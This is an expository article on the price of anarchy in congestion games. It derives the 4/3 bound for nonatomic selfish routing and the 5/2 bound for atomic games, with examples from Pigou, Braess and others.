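# The price of anarchy in congestion games with myopic players

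## What is a congestion game, and what does the price of anarchy measure?

A congestion game is a model of people sharing resources that slow down with use. Each player picks a set of resources, such as the roads on a route to work or the links that carry a file across a network, and the delay on each resource depends only on how many players use it. Each player wants a short delay for herself. A driver who joins a busy road has no reason to consider the delay she adds for everyone already there, so the total delay can end up larger than necessary. The price of anarchy measures this loss as the total delay at the worst stable outcome divided by the smallest total delay that any assignment could achieve.

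The subject belongs to algorithmic game theory, the part of computer science that studies systems whose users act in their own interest. Its best-known results on congestion games are that, when each delay grows linearly with use, the worst-case price of anarchy is 4/3 for a continuous stream of individually negligible players and 5/2 for a finite number of players, regardless of network size. Both results hold for myopic players, who choose the option with the least delay given what the others are doing now, without predicting how the others will react.

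### Players, resources and costs

An atomic congestion game has a finite set E of resources and n players, each large enough to affect congestion. Player i has a list Sᵢ of allowed choices, each of which is a set of resources. In a road network, the resources are roads, and each choice is a path from the player's starting point to her destination. An outcome s = (s₁, …, sₙ) consists of one choice for each player.

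The load xₑ(s) on a resource e is the number of players whose choice includes e. A latency function ℓₑ turns that load into a delay, which every user of the resource suffers alike. Player i pays the sum of the delays on the resources she has chosen:

Cᵢ(s) = Σ ℓₑ(xₑ(s)), summed over the resources e in sᵢ.

The social cost adds up what all the players pay. Since each of the xₑ users of a resource pays ℓₑ(xₑ), the same total comes from going through the resources one by one:

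C(s) = Σᵢ Cᵢ(s) = Σₑ xₑ(s) · ℓₑ(xₑ(s)).

For road traffic, the social cost is the total time that all drivers spend travelling, in person-hours. The optimum is the outcome with the smallest social cost.

Most of the exact results concern affine latency functions, ℓₑ(x) = aₑx + bₑ with aₑ, bₑ ≥ 0, where bₑ is the delay that does not depend on traffic and aₑ is the delay that each user adds. Many authors call all of these functions linear, including Sakos (2025) in *Lecture 15—Price of Anarchy*, but *The Complexity of Nash Equilibrium in Network Congestion and Coordination Games* (2026) uses "linear" only for latencies with no constant term.

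In a nonatomic game, a continuum of players replaces the n individuals, and the load on a resource is an amount of traffic instead of a head count. Sakos reaches this model by taking a limit as the number of drivers, n, grows. Each driver chooses between a road whose delay equals the fraction of drivers on it and a road whose delay is always 1. A driver who switches roads changes the first road's delay by 1/n, which approaches zero as n grows, so only the fractions matter in the limit.

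### Equilibrium, and two kinds of myopic play

A best response is a choice that minimises a player's cost given what the others choose. A pure Nash equilibrium is an outcome s in which every player's choice is a best response, so Cᵢ(s) ≤ Cᵢ(s′ᵢ, s₋ᵢ) for every player i and every alternative s′ᵢ in Sᵢ, where s₋ᵢ is the choices of everyone except i. "Pure" means that players do not randomise. The nonatomic counterpart is the Wardrop equilibrium, in which every route in use is at least as fast as any other route open to the same traffic.

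An atomic game can have several equilibria with different social costs. The price of anarchy is the social cost of the worst equilibrium divided by that of the optimum. The price of stability uses the best equilibrium instead, and suits situations where a planner can propose an outcome but cannot stop players from deviating from it. Both ratios are at least 1. The price of anarchy of a class of games, such as all atomic games with affine latencies, is the largest value that games in the class reach or approach. The figures 4/3 and 5/2 are prices of anarchy for classes of games.

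Equilibrium players show one kind of myopia when they judge a change of route. A driver works out the delay on another route as if everyone else would stay put, even if her move would prompt others to move. In a nonatomic game this assumption is harmless, because one negligible driver changes nobody's delay, so the others have no reason to react. With three or four players, the assumption limits what they foresee.

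Greedy players are myopic during play. They move one at a time, and each makes a best response to the current choices without predicting what later players will do. If every player moves exactly once, the sequence is called a one-round walk. It may not end at an equilibrium, since a road that was empty when the first player chose it can be full by the time the last player has moved. A bound on the price of anarchy therefore does not automatically apply to greedy play that stops before reaching an equilibrium.

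### Rosenthal's potential

Some games have no pure Nash equilibrium at all. In matching pennies, where one player wins if two coins match and the other wins if they differ, somebody always wants to change. The economist Robert Rosenthal proved in 1973 that this cannot happen in an atomic congestion game. His proof uses a single function of the outcome, the potential:

Φ(s) = Σₑ [ℓₑ(1) + ℓₑ(2) + … + ℓₑ(xₑ(s))].

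The potential equals the total delay the players would face if they arrived one at a time and each player's delay were fixed on arrival, unaffected by the players who came later. This total is the same for every order of arrival.

When one player changes her choice and the others keep theirs, the brackets change only for the resources she leaves or joins. The bracket for a resource she leaves loses its last term, ℓₑ(xₑ), which is the delay she experienced there. The bracket for a resource she joins gains the term ℓₑ(xₑ + 1), which is the delay she will now experience there. The potential therefore changes by the same amount as her total delay, so any move that reduces her delay also lowers the potential.

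A finite game has finitely many outcomes, so at least one of them has the smallest potential. That outcome is a pure Nash equilibrium, because any player who gained by changing only her own strategy would push the potential below its minimum. Players who keep making improving moves, one at a time, must eventually stop, because the potential falls at every step and no outcome can recur. The argument does not guarantee that they stop within a practical number of steps.

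For nonatomic games, an integral replaces the sum, and the potential is Σₑ ∫₀^{fₑ} ℓₑ(x) dx, where fₑ is the traffic on e. *Learning-Augmented Coordination Mechanisms* (2026) notes that pure Nash equilibria of an atomic game correspond to local optima of its potential, while equilibria of a nonatomic game are global minimisers. This is why the best and worst equilibria of an atomic game can differ in social cost. Sakos notes that all equilibria of a nonatomic game have the same social cost if latencies are continuous and nondecreasing.

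The potential differs from the social cost, and a move that lowers one can raise the other. With affine latencies, though, the two cannot drift far apart. Take a resource with latency ax + b and load x. Its share of the potential is

(a + b) + (2a + b) + … + (xa + b) = a·x(x + 1)/2 + bx,

and its share of the social cost is ax² + bx. For every whole number x, x² is at least x(x + 1)/2 and at most x(x + 1). Adding up over all resources gives

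Φ(s) ≤ C(s) ≤ 2Φ(s).

Let m be the outcome with the smallest potential and o the optimum. With affine latencies, C(m) ≤ 2Φ(m) ≤ 2Φ(o) ≤ 2C(o). Since m is an equilibrium, the price of stability is at most 2. This argument does not bound the worst equilibrium, which may be a local minimum with a higher potential than the optimum.

### A game with two players

Two drivers each choose between a narrow road with latency x and a wide road with constant latency 2. There are three outcomes if we ignore which driver is which.

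| Outcome | Delays | Social cost | Potential | Equilibrium? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both on the narrow road | 2 and 2 | 4 | 3 | Yes |
| One on each road | 1 and 2 | 3 | 3 | Yes |
| Both on the wide road | 2 and 2 | 4 | 4 | No |

When both drivers take the narrow road, each waits 2 and would still wait 2 on the wide road, so neither gains by switching. When they split, the driver on the narrow road waits 1 and would wait longer on the wide road, while the driver on the wide road waits 2 and would still wait 2 if she switched. Both outcomes are equilibria. The total wait is 4 in the worse equilibrium and 3 at the optimum, so the price of anarchy is 4/3. The better equilibrium is the optimum, so the price of stability is 1.

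Greedy play can lead to a total delay of either 3 or 4. The first driver takes the narrow road, where her delay is 1. The second driver then faces a delay of 2 on either road, so the outcome depends on how she breaks the tie. If she also takes the narrow road, the first driver's delay doubles and the total is 4 instead of 3.

Breaking that tie changes the equilibria. If the wide road takes slightly less than 2, a driver on the crowded narrow road gains by leaving it, so the split is the only equilibrium and the price of anarchy drops to 1. If the wide road takes slightly more than 2, both drivers strictly prefer the narrow road, and the price of anarchy and the price of stability are both just under 4/3. Hill, Collins and Brown (2026) prove in *On the Fragility of Worst-Case Nash Equilibria in Atomic Congestion Games* that in any game that attains the worst ratio for its class, every player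 is indifferent between her equilibrium choice and her choice at the optimum. They call such equilibria fragile, which is fair for the exact maximum, but the example with the slightly slower wide road shows that an equilibrium can be nearly as bad without any tie.

The price of stability is 1 only because there are two drivers. Sakos treats the same network with n drivers and a constant latency of n. For every even n, the worst equilibrium costs n² and the optimum costs ¾n², so the price of anarchy stays at 4/3. The best equilibrium puts a single driver on the wide road. With ten drivers, it costs 91 against an optimum of 75, and the price of stability rises towards 4/3 as n grows.

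### Why a ratio, and why the worst equilibrium

The observation that free choice of route can waste time is much older than the price of anarchy. In the first edition of *The Economics of Welfare* (1920), Arthur Pigou described two roads joining the same two points. He wrote that moving a few carts from one road to the other could greatly ease traffic on the first while barely slowing the second. The passage contains no numbers. McDonald (2013) reprints it in *Pigou, Knight, Diminishing Returns, and Optimal Pigouvian Congestion Tolls* and shows that Pigou meant it to illustrate industries with diminishing returns. Pigou dropped the passage from the second edition, and transport economists took it up again only in the 1950s. Rosenthal proved in 1973 that congestion games have equilibria, but left open how good those equilibria are.

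In *Worst-case Equilibria*, Koutsoupias and Papadimitriou (1999) asked how much performance the Internet loses because its users act selfishly. Computer scientists already measured two related kinds of loss, usually by the worst-case ratio between the cost achieved and the optimal cost. Online algorithms lose performance because they must decide before seeing all their input, and approximation algorithms because they have too little computing time to find the best answer. Koutsoupias and Papadimitriou applied the same ratio to the loss caused by a lack of coordination. Earlier studies had mostly compared the optimum with the best equilibrium. Koutsoupias and Papadimitriou used the worst equilibrium instead, on the ground that steering players to a good one is already a form of coordination.

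Koutsoupias and Papadimitriou originally called this measure the "coordination ratio". When they published the journal version under the same title (2009), they used "price of anarchy" in the abstract, as it was by then the standard term. In their original model, players sent traffic over parallel links and could randomise their choices. The social cost was the expected load on the busiest link rather than total delay. If two players with one unit of traffic each toss a coin to choose between two identical links, the expected maximum load is 3/2, compared with an optimum of 1. Koutsoupias and Papadimitriou proved that no equilibrium on two identical links has a higher ratio of social cost to the optimum.

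Because the price of anarchy is a ratio, it doesn't depend on the units of delay, and one constant can bound it for networks of any size. But adding a fixed amount to every delay does change it, even though no driver's choice is affected. Suppose both roads in the two-driver game end at a bridge that always takes 10 minutes to cross. The equilibria are the same as before and the worst one still wastes one minute, but the ratio falls from 4/3 to 24/23. Subtracting 0.9 from each of the original delays instead raises the ratio to about 1.83, because the latencies become x − 0.9 and 1.1 and the two equilibria have total delays of 2.2 and 1.2. *Paradoxes of Game Theoretic Equilibria and Price of Anarchy* (Piliouras, Gemp and colleagues, 2026) proves that once affine latencies may have negative coefficients, the price of anarchy is unbounded, even with two players and at most four resources, and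 even if every delay that can occur is positive. The constant bounds therefore depend on the requirement that aₑ and bₑ are not negative.

The ratio also does not measure how likely the worst equilibrium is or how the delay is divided among the players. In the two-driver game, moving from the worst equilibrium to the optimum cuts one driver's delay from 2 to 1, while the driver on the wide road still has a delay of 2. If the social cost were the longest delay instead of the sum, every outcome of this game would have a social cost of 2, and its price of anarchy would be 1.

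## How inefficient is selfish routing when each driver is negligible?

When latencies are affine and each driver is a negligible part of the traffic, total travel time under selfish routing is at most a third higher than under the best possible routing. *How Bad is Selfish Routing?* (Roughgarden and Tardos, 2001) proved this for every network and showed that a network of just two roads can reach the bound. If latencies can rise more steeply, the ratio between the two travel times has no upper limit. For that case, the paper proved that total travel time under selfish routing is at most that of the best possible routing of twice as much traffic.

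### Pigou's two roads

Pigou described carts choosing between two roads, and later authors added numbers to his example. One unit of traffic travels between two points. The narrow road has latency x, where x is the share of traffic using it, and the wide road always has latency 1.

The narrow road takes less than 1 unless everybody is on it, so any driver on the wide road would gain by switching. At equilibrium all the traffic is on the narrow road, every driver has a delay of 1, and the social cost is 1. If a planner sends only a share x down the narrow road, the social cost is

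x · x + (1 − x) · 1 = x² − x + 1,

which is smallest at x = 1/2, where it equals 3/4. The price of anarchy is 1 ÷ 3/4 = 4/3. At the optimum, half of the drivers have a delay of 1/2 and the other half still have a delay of 1, so the planner's routing helps half of them and harms nobody.

A driver who joins the narrow road has a delay of x and slows the traffic already there, which adds another x to the total. She therefore adds 2x to total delay, compared with 1 on the wide road, and the optimum is where these are equal, at x = 1/2. But she compares only her own delay of x with 1, so she still chooses the narrow road when x is above 1/2 and her choice increases total delay. With a toll worth 1/2 on the narrow road, drivers would compare x + 1/2 with 1 and divide evenly. *Routing Games* (Roughgarden, 2007) gives the general rule that if each road's toll equals the delay that one more driver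 would add for the others at the optimum, the optimum becomes an equilibrium. The calculation counts only delay as a social loss and treats the toll as a transfer.

### Wardrop equilibrium and Braess's free link

A general network can carry several groups of traffic, each with its own origin and destination. Group i has an amount rᵢ of traffic. A flow f divides each group among its routes, putting traffic fₑ on road e. The social cost of the flow is C(f) = Σₑ fₑ · ℓₑ(fₑ). Throughout this section, the latency functions ℓₑ are continuous, nonnegative and nondecreasing.

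At a Wardrop equilibrium, no group uses a route when a faster one is open to it, so all the routes group i uses have the same delay, Lᵢ. The social cost is therefore Σᵢ rᵢLᵢ. J. G. Wardrop stated the equilibrium condition in 1952 as the first of two principles for road traffic. His second principle, that the average journey time is a minimum, describes the optimum. Correa, Schulz and Stier-Moses (2004), in *Selfish Routing in Capacitated Networks*, trace the idea of this equilibrium to Kohl in 1841 and Knight in 1924.

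In 1968 Dietrich Braess showed that an extra road can make a Wardrop equilibrium worse for everybody. In the usual version of his example, one unit of traffic travels from s to t through either junction v or junction w. The roads from s to v and from w to t have latency x, and the roads from v to t and from s to w have constant latency 1. At equilibrium the traffic divides evenly, and each driver has a total latency of 1/2 + 1 = 3/2, which is also the optimum.

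Adding a zero-latency link from v to w opens a third route, s–v–w–t, which uses both roads with latency x.

| Route | Delay if traffic stays on the two old routes | Delay if everybody takes the new route |
|---|---|---|
| s–v–t | 3/2 | 2 |
| s–w–t | 3/2 | 2 |
| s–v–w–t | 1 | 2 |

The old traffic split is no longer an equilibrium, because a driver who switches to the new route cuts her delay from 3/2 to 1. The new route is never slower than either old one, and it is strictly faster than any old route that still carries traffic. The only equilibrium therefore has every driver on the new route, with a delay of 2. Closing the link would make all drivers better off, but no driver can gain by avoiding it alone. The optimal average delay is still 3/2, because even a planner could not use the link to reduce it. The price of anarchy is therefore 2 ÷ 3/2 = 4/3, the same as on Pigou's two roads.

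### The variational inequality

The proofs below all start from one property of Wardrop equilibria. Let f be an equilibrium, and freeze the delay on every road at its equilibrium value, ℓₑ(fₑ), so that it no longer responds to traffic. Then no other flow g that carries the same traffic is cheaper than f:

Σₑ ℓₑ(fₑ) · fₑ ≤ Σₑ ℓₑ(fₑ) · gₑ.

When delays are frozen, extra traffic doesn't slow anyone down, so total travel time is lowest when everyone takes a route that is shortest at those delays, as they do in equilibrium by definition. Conversely, any flow that satisfies the inequality against every alternative g must be an equilibrium, since otherwise moving some traffic to a faster route would lower the right-hand side below the left. Mathematicians call this characterisation a variational inequality, and Correa and colleagues credit it to Smith (1979).

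Its left-hand side is the true social cost C(f), but the right-hand side is not the true cost of g, because g would change the delays. In Pigou's network both roads take 1 at equilibrium, so every flow costs 1 at frozen delays, but the true cost of the even split is 3/4. The whole saving of 1/4 comes from faster travel on the narrow road once half the traffic has left it, an effect that a myopic driver ignores.

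The variational inequality also explains why all equilibria of a nonatomic game have the same social cost. Suppose f and h are both equilibria of one game. Apply the inequality to f with h as the alternative, then to h with f as the alternative, and add the results:

Σₑ (ℓₑ(fₑ) − ℓₑ(hₑ)) · (fₑ − hₑ) ≤ 0.

Latencies never fall as traffic rises, so the two brackets for a road cannot have opposite signs, and no term of the sum is negative. Every term must therefore be zero. Each road has the same delay in both equilibria, although the traffic on it may differ where its latency function is flat. Each group's fastest route takes equally long in f and h, so the totals are equal. Beckmann, McGuire and Winsten first proved this in 1956, using the potential function. The price of anarchy therefore equals the price of stability in a nonatomic game.

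This uniqueness can fail when roads have hard capacity limits. Correa and colleagues take Braess's network with the free link, cap each of the roads with latency x at 1/2, and add a direct road from s to t with a constant delay M. If half the traffic takes the route s–v–w–t, it fills both capped roads, and the other half must take the direct road. Nobody can switch to a faster route with room on it, so this is an equilibrium, with a total travel time of (M + 1)/2. The optimum has a total travel time of 3/2 and is also an equilibrium. As M grows, the worst equilibrium becomes arbitrarily worse than the optimum, even with affine latencies, but Correa and colleagues prove that the best equilibrium stays within the usual bound of 4/3.

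### Proof of the 4/3 bound

Without such limits, let f be an equilibrium, let g be any other flow that carries the same traffic, and let each latency be ℓₑ(x) = aₑx + bₑ with aₑ, bₑ ≥ 0. The short proof by Correa and colleagues begins with the variational inequality:

C(f) ≤ Σₑ (aₑfₑ + bₑ) · gₑ = Σₑ aₑfₑgₑ + Σₑ bₑgₑ.

This is the only point at which it matters that f is an equilibrium. The products fₑgₑ mix the two flows, and the next task is to separate them. For any real numbers x and y, the square (x/2 − y)² is at least zero, and multiplying it out gives

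xy ≤ x²/4 + y².

Put x = fₑ and y = gₑ, and multiply by aₑ, which preserves the inequality because aₑ is not negative. Summing over the roads gives

C(f) ≤ Σₑ (aₑgₑ² + bₑgₑ) + ¼ Σₑ aₑfₑ².

The first sum is exactly C(g), because latencies are affine. The second sum, Σₑ aₑfₑ², is C(f) without its constant terms bₑfₑ, so it is at most C(f) provided that no bₑ is negative. Hence

C(f) ≤ C(g) + ¼ C(f), and so C(f) ≤ (4/3) · C(g).

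Choosing the optimum as g completes the proof. ∎

In a worst case, every step holds with equality. This requires the optimum to put exactly half the equilibrium traffic on every road whose delay depends on traffic, and every road used at equilibrium to have no fixed delay. Pigou's network and Braess's network with the free link both meet these conditions. A fixed delay on the roads that drivers use makes the last step a strict inequality, which is why the ten-minute bridge in the previous section lowered the ratio.

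Roughgarden and Tardos originally proved the bound by building up the optimum in two stages. If latencies are affine, halving the equilibrium flow on every road gives the optimum for half the traffic, with total delay at least C(f)/4. An extra driver on any route would then increase the total delay, including her effect on others, by that route's delay at the original equilibrium. Adding the second half of the traffic therefore adds at least C(f)/2, so the optimum for all the traffic has total delay at least ¾C(f). In Pigou's network, the two stages add exactly 1/4 and 1/2.

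Roughgarden and Tardos also give a quicker argument for a weaker bound. Every equilibrium of a nonatomic game minimises the potential, so the potential argument that bounds the price of stability of atomic games by 2 applies to every equilibrium. The price of anarchy of nonatomic games is therefore at most 2. As far as Roughgarden and Tardos knew, even this bound was new for selfish routing.

The theorem limits the damage from Braess's paradox. Adding roads to a network leaves the old equilibrium available as a flow, so the new optimum has no more total latency than the old equilibrium. With affine latencies, the new equilibrium therefore has at most 4/3 of the old one's total latency, and Braess's example reaches that limit. The bound also applies to a mechanical version of the paradox that Cohen and Horowitz described in 1991, in which a weight hangs from a network of strings and springs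 and rises when somebody cuts a taut string. Distance corresponds to delay, and force to traffic. Roughgarden and Tardos deduce that cutting strings and springs can reduce the weight's distance from the support by at most a quarter.

### The same proof as a picture

Correa, Schulz and Stier-Moses turn the algebra into a comparison of areas in *A Geometric Approach to the Price of Anarchy in Nonatomic Congestion Games*. One road's latency can be drawn as a straight line, with traffic on the horizontal axis and delay on the vertical axis. The rectangle from the origin to (fₑ, ℓₑ(fₑ)) has area fₑ · ℓₑ(fₑ), which is the road's share of the equilibrium cost.

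Now suppose the optimum puts less traffic on the road, gₑ < fₑ. Each of those gₑ drivers saves ℓₑ(fₑ) − ℓₑ(gₑ) compared with the frozen delay. Their total saving is the area of a smaller rectangle in the top left corner of the large one, with its lower right corner on the latency line. The smaller rectangle lies inside the right-angled triangle bounded by the latency line, the vertical axis and the top edge of the large rectangle. It covers at most half of the triangle, which covers at most half of the large rectangle. The saving is therefore at most a quarter of the road's equilibrium cost.

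If the optimum puts more traffic on a road than the equilibrium does, there is no saving on that road, since it is at least as slow as at equilibrium. Summed over all roads, the savings are at most C(f)/4, so the optimum's total travel time is at most C(f)/4 below what it would be with delays frozen at their equilibrium values. By the variational inequality, the total with frozen delays is at least C(f). The optimum's total travel time is therefore at least ¾C(f).

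In the picture, a latency function that stays low and then rises sharply leaves room for a much larger rectangle above the curve than a straight line does, so the saving can approach the whole equilibrium cost.

### Why the network's shape does not affect the bound

The way the roads connect matters only for the variational inequality, which holds on every network. The rest of the argument, in both the algebra and the picture, compares the two flows one road at a time. A complicated network therefore cannot waste a larger fraction of total travel time than the bound for the worst single road, and Pigou's network already reaches that bound.

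*The Price of Anarchy is Independent of the Network Topology* (Roughgarden, 2002) extended this from affine latencies to other classes of functions. Any latency function ℓ and amount of traffic r define a Pigou-style network of two roads, one with latency ℓ and the other with constant latency ℓ(r). Putting all the traffic on the variable road is an equilibrium, with total latency r · ℓ(r). If only x stays on that road, the total latency is x · ℓ(x) + (r − x) · ℓ(r). Let α be the largest ratio of the first total to the second, over all functions ℓ in the class and all choices of r and x.

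To see that no larger network exceeds α, consider a road e in any network and set r = fₑ and x = gₑ. The definition of α gives

gₑ · ℓₑ(gₑ) ≥ (1/α) · fₑ · ℓₑ(fₑ) + (gₑ − fₑ) · ℓₑ(fₑ).

When we sum over the roads, the left side becomes C(g) and the first term on the right becomes C(f)/α. By the variational inequality, the remaining terms add up to at least zero, so C(f) ≤ α · C(g). For affine latencies, α is 4/3. Roughgarden's original proof assumed that x · ℓ(x) is convex for each latency function, and Correa and colleagues later removed that assumption.

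A two-road network reaches the worst case only if the class contains the constant latencies that the second road needs. If every road has the latency 1 + x, for example, the worst cases need separate paths from one origin to one destination that can contain several roads. If every latency is proportional to traffic, ℓₑ(x) = aₑx, the equilibrium is always optimal. A driver's full effect on the total is then 2aₑx on each road, twice her own delay, so drivers and the planner rank routes the same way.

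The result also depends on each driver being negligible. Roughgarden notes that when each driver controls more than a negligible share of the traffic, selfish routing can be more inefficient in general networks than on parallel roads.

### A guarantee for every latency function

If the narrow road's latency in Pigou's network is changed to xᵖ, all drivers still take that road at equilibrium, and the average travel time is still 1. But when p is large, diverting a small fraction of them to the wide road makes the narrow road almost instantaneous for the rest. With p = 100, the optimum diverts about 4.5% of the traffic and has an average travel time of about 0.055, so the equilibrium average is about 18 times as long. As p grows, the optimal average approaches zero and the ratio grows without limit.

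Roughgarden and Tardos proved that if f is an equilibrium flow and g is any flow that carries twice as much traffic as f for every group, then C(f) ≤ C(g). Latencies need only be continuous, nonnegative and nondecreasing.

Their proof replaces each latency function by a larger one that never falls below its equilibrium value. The variational inequality gives a shorter route. Halving g on every road gives a flow that carries the original traffic, so the variational inequality applies to it, and doubling both sides gives

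2C(f) ≤ Σₑ ℓₑ(fₑ) · gₑ.

On each road, the term on the right satisfies

ℓₑ(fₑ) · gₑ ≤ ℓₑ(gₑ) · gₑ + ℓₑ(fₑ) · fₑ.

If gₑ ≥ fₑ, this holds because ℓₑ(fₑ) ≤ ℓₑ(gₑ), so the first term on the right is already large enough. If gₑ < fₑ, the second term is large enough. Summing over the roads gives 2C(f) ≤ C(g) + C(f), and hence C(f) ≤ C(g). ∎

If g routes 1 + δ times the traffic instead of twice, the same steps give C(f) ≤ C(g)/δ. The factor of 2 is the best possible for general latencies, as the road with latency x¹⁰⁰ illustrates. When the traffic doubles to 2 units, the optimum sends about 0.955 units down the narrow road and the rest down the wide one, at a total cost of about 1.055. The equilibrium cost for the original traffic is 1, and the gap between the two costs closes as the exponent grows.

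For affine latencies, the equilibrium f costs no more than any flow g that carries 5/4 times the traffic. Since (4/5)g carries the original traffic, the variational inequality gives (5/4)C(f) ≤ Σₑ ℓₑ(fₑ) · gₑ. By the proof of the 4/3 bound, this sum is at most C(g) + ¼C(f), so C(f) ≤ C(g). Correa and colleagues give this argument and credit the routing version of the result to Chakrabarty (2004). In Pigou's original network, the optimum for 5/4 units puts 1/2 on the narrow road and 3/4 on the wide one. It costs 1/4 + 3/4 = 1, the same as the equilibrium for one unit.

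A price of anarchy bound compares equilibrium and optimum at the same level of traffic, whereas the double-traffic theorem compares them at different levels and so does not directly show how much a planner could save today. Roughgarden's *Resource Augmentation* explains the difference by plotting the cost of the algorithm or equilibrium and the optimal cost as two curves against the available resources. A ratio bound limits the vertical gap between the curves, while a guarantee such as the double-traffic theorem limits the horizontal gap. Where the curves are steep, the vertical gap can be enormous even when the horizontal gap is small.

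The theorem does bound the price of anarchy in networks whose delays are not too sensitive to traffic. The optimum for a given amount of traffic costs at least as much as the equilibrium for half that amount. The price of anarchy is therefore at most the factor by which the equilibrium cost would fall if the traffic were halved.

We can state the same result with the traffic fixed and the roads improved. If an upgrade changes each latency from ℓₑ(x) to ℓₑ(x/2)/2, then total travel time under selfish routing on the upgraded network is no greater than under optimal routing on the old one. In a standard model of queues, a link of capacity u has latency 1/(u − x). The new latency is 1/(2u − x), so the upgrade doubles every link's capacity. Roughgarden (2016), in *Over-Provisioning and Atomic Selfish Routing*, presents the result as a modest improvement in technology that does more good than dictatorial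 control. Doubling capacity may be modest for a data network, but it would be difficult for a city's roads.

The theorem depends on drivers being negligible. Roughgarden and Tardos show that no comparable guarantee holds for general latencies when finitely many users must each send all their traffic along a single path, although a version holds if no user controls too much traffic and latencies are not too steep. A non-negligible driver changes the delay on any road she joins, so the fixed delays in the variational inequality are no longer the ones she would face if she switched routes.

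## Why is the bound 5/2 when there are finitely many players?

When players are not negligibly small, each one slows down any resource she switches to. A resource that looks faster may therefore be no faster once she joins it, so she keeps a choice that a negligible player would abandon. This allows worse equilibria, and with affine latencies the price of anarchy rises from 4/3 to exactly 5/2. Christodoulou and Koutsoupias, in *The Price of Anarchy of Finite Congestion Games*, and Awerbuch, Azar and Epstein, in *The Price of Routing Unsplittable Flow*, proved this independently and presented it at the same conference in 2005.

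Suppose one driver is on a road with latency x. The delay is 1, but a second driver would face a delay of 2 by joining. The equilibria of an atomic game can also differ in social cost, so an upper bound has to cover the worst of them. The best one needs a separate analysis.

### Proof of the 5/2 bound

Let s be an equilibrium and o the optimum. Write zₑ for the load on resource e in s and yₑ for its load in o. If player i switched from sᵢ to her optimal choice oᵢ, the load on each resource in oᵢ would be zₑ + 1, or just zₑ if she was using it already. She does not gain by switching, so

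Cᵢ(s) ≤ Σ ℓₑ(zₑ + 1), summed over the resources e in oᵢ.

Now add up these inequalities for all players. Resource e belongs to the optimal choices of yₑ players, so it appears yₑ times on the right:

C(s) ≤ Σₑ yₑ · ℓₑ(zₑ + 1) = Σₑ aₑyₑ(zₑ + 1) + Σₑ bₑyₑ.

As in the nonatomic proof, the next step separates the two sets of loads. For all non-negative whole numbers y and z,

y(z + 1) ≤ (5/3)y² + (1/3)z².

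To check this, we multiply by 3 and move everything to one side, which leaves 5y² + z² − 3yz − 3y ≥ 0. If y = 0, the left side is z². If y = 1, it is (z − 1)(z − 2), which is never negative for a whole number z. If y is 2 or more, the left side is smallest at z = 3y/2, where it equals y(11y/4 − 3), which is positive.

Applying the inequality to every resource gives

C(s) ≤ (5/3) Σₑ aₑyₑ² + (1/3) Σₑ aₑzₑ² + Σₑ bₑyₑ ≤ (5/3)C(o) + (1/3)C(s),

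where the last step uses bₑ ≥ 0. Hence (2/3)C(s) ≤ (5/3)C(o), and C(s) ≤ (5/2)C(o). ∎

The proof needs whole numbers because the separating inequality fails at y = 1 and z = 3/2, where the left side is 2.5 and the right side is about 2.42. Awerbuch and colleagues also rely on whole numbers when they complete a square around z = 3y/2 and use the fact that a whole number z is at least 1/2 away from 3/2. They adapted their inequalities from Suri, Tóth and Zhou, who had proved the upper bound of 5/2 a year earlier for players who each choose a single server.

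The constants 5/3 and 1/3 come from two pairs of loads. If y(z + 1) ≤ λy² + μz² for all whole numbers y and z, with μ below 1, the same argument bounds the ratio by λ/(1 − μ). Later work generalised this method and called it smoothness. The case y = z = 1 requires λ + μ ≥ 2, and the case y = 1, z = 2 requires λ + 4μ ≥ 3. Among the constants that meet both conditions, λ = 5/3 and μ = 1/3 give the smallest bound. In a worst-case game, the optimum should therefore put one player on each resource and the equilibrium should put one or two there.

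This is why a large number of players does not bring the bound down to 4/3; the number sharing each resource has to be large. Suppose the optimum puts at least k players on every resource it uses, so that yₑ ≤ yₑ²/k. The nonatomic inequality yz ≤ z²/4 + y² then gives C(s) ≤ ¼C(s) + (1 + 1/k)C(o), so the ratio is at most (4/3)(1 + 1/k). For k = 10, this is about 1.47. A game with a million players can still have a ratio of 5/2 if only one or two of them use each resource.

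### Three players in each other's way

Christodoulou and Koutsoupias match the bound with a game that has six resources, h₁ to h₃ and g₁ to g₃, each with latency x. Player i chooses either {hᵢ, gᵢ} or {gᵢ₊₁, hᵢ₋₁, hᵢ₊₁}, where the indices wrap around, so 1 follows 3.

| Player | First choice | Second choice |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | h₁, g₁ | g₂, h₃, h₂ |
| 2 | h₂, g₂ | g₃, h₁, h₃ |
| 3 | h₃, g₃ | g₁, h₂, h₁ |

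If everybody makes the first choice, no two players share a resource. Each player's total delay is 1 + 1 = 2, and the social cost is 6. No outcome has a lower social cost, because every choice contains at least two resources and the delay on each is at least 1.

If everybody makes the second choice, each g has one user and each h has two. Player 1 is alone on g₂, shares h₃ with player 2 and shares h₂ with player 3, so she pays 1 + 2 + 2 = 5. If she switched to her first choice, she would join players 2 and 3 on h₁ and player 3 on g₁, and would still pay 3 + 2 = 5. The same is true of the other two players, so this outcome is an equilibrium. Its social cost is 15, which is 5/2 times the optimal cost of 6.

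The first choices are also an equilibrium, since a player who switched alone would raise her cost from 2 to 6. The price of stability of this game is therefore 1. In the bad equilibrium, each player's first choice is congested by the other two, who are there because their own first choices are congested. All three would lower their costs by 3 if they switched together, but each assumes the other two will stay put. Each player's two options have exactly equal cost in this equilibrium, so one player can switch without raising her cost, and that is enough to start the equilibrium's collapse.

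The same pattern works in any circle of length three or more, so the worst-case ratio is exactly 5/2 for every number of players except one and two.

The game can be defined without a road network, but Awerbuch and colleagues reach the same ratio on a network with three junctions, U, V and W. The roads from V to U and from W to U take no time, and the other four have latency x. Each of the four drivers can take a direct road or a detour.

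| Driver | Trip | Delay if all go direct | Detour | Delay if all take detours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | U to V | 1 | U–W–V | 2 + 1 = 3 |
| 2 | U to W | 1 | U–V–W | 2 + 1 = 3 |
| 3 | V to W | 1 | V–U–W | 0 + 2 = 2 |
| 4 | W to V | 1 | W–U–V | 0 + 2 = 2 |

When all four take detours, the direct roads of drivers 1 and 2 have two users each, and those of drivers 3 and 4 have one each. Switching to the direct road would therefore give drivers 1 and 2 a delay of 3 and drivers 3 and 4 a delay of 2, the same as on their detours. The total delay is 10, compared with 4 at the optimum.

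### Which simple games reach the bound?

Two parallel roads are enough to produce the worst ratio in nonatomic games, but not in atomic games. If every player may use any of several parallel links, the price of anarchy in atomic games is only 4/3, a result that *Tight Bounds for Selfish and Greedy Load Balancing* (Caragiannis, Flammini and colleagues, 2006) credits to earlier work. The two-driver game with a narrow and a wide road reaches this ratio.

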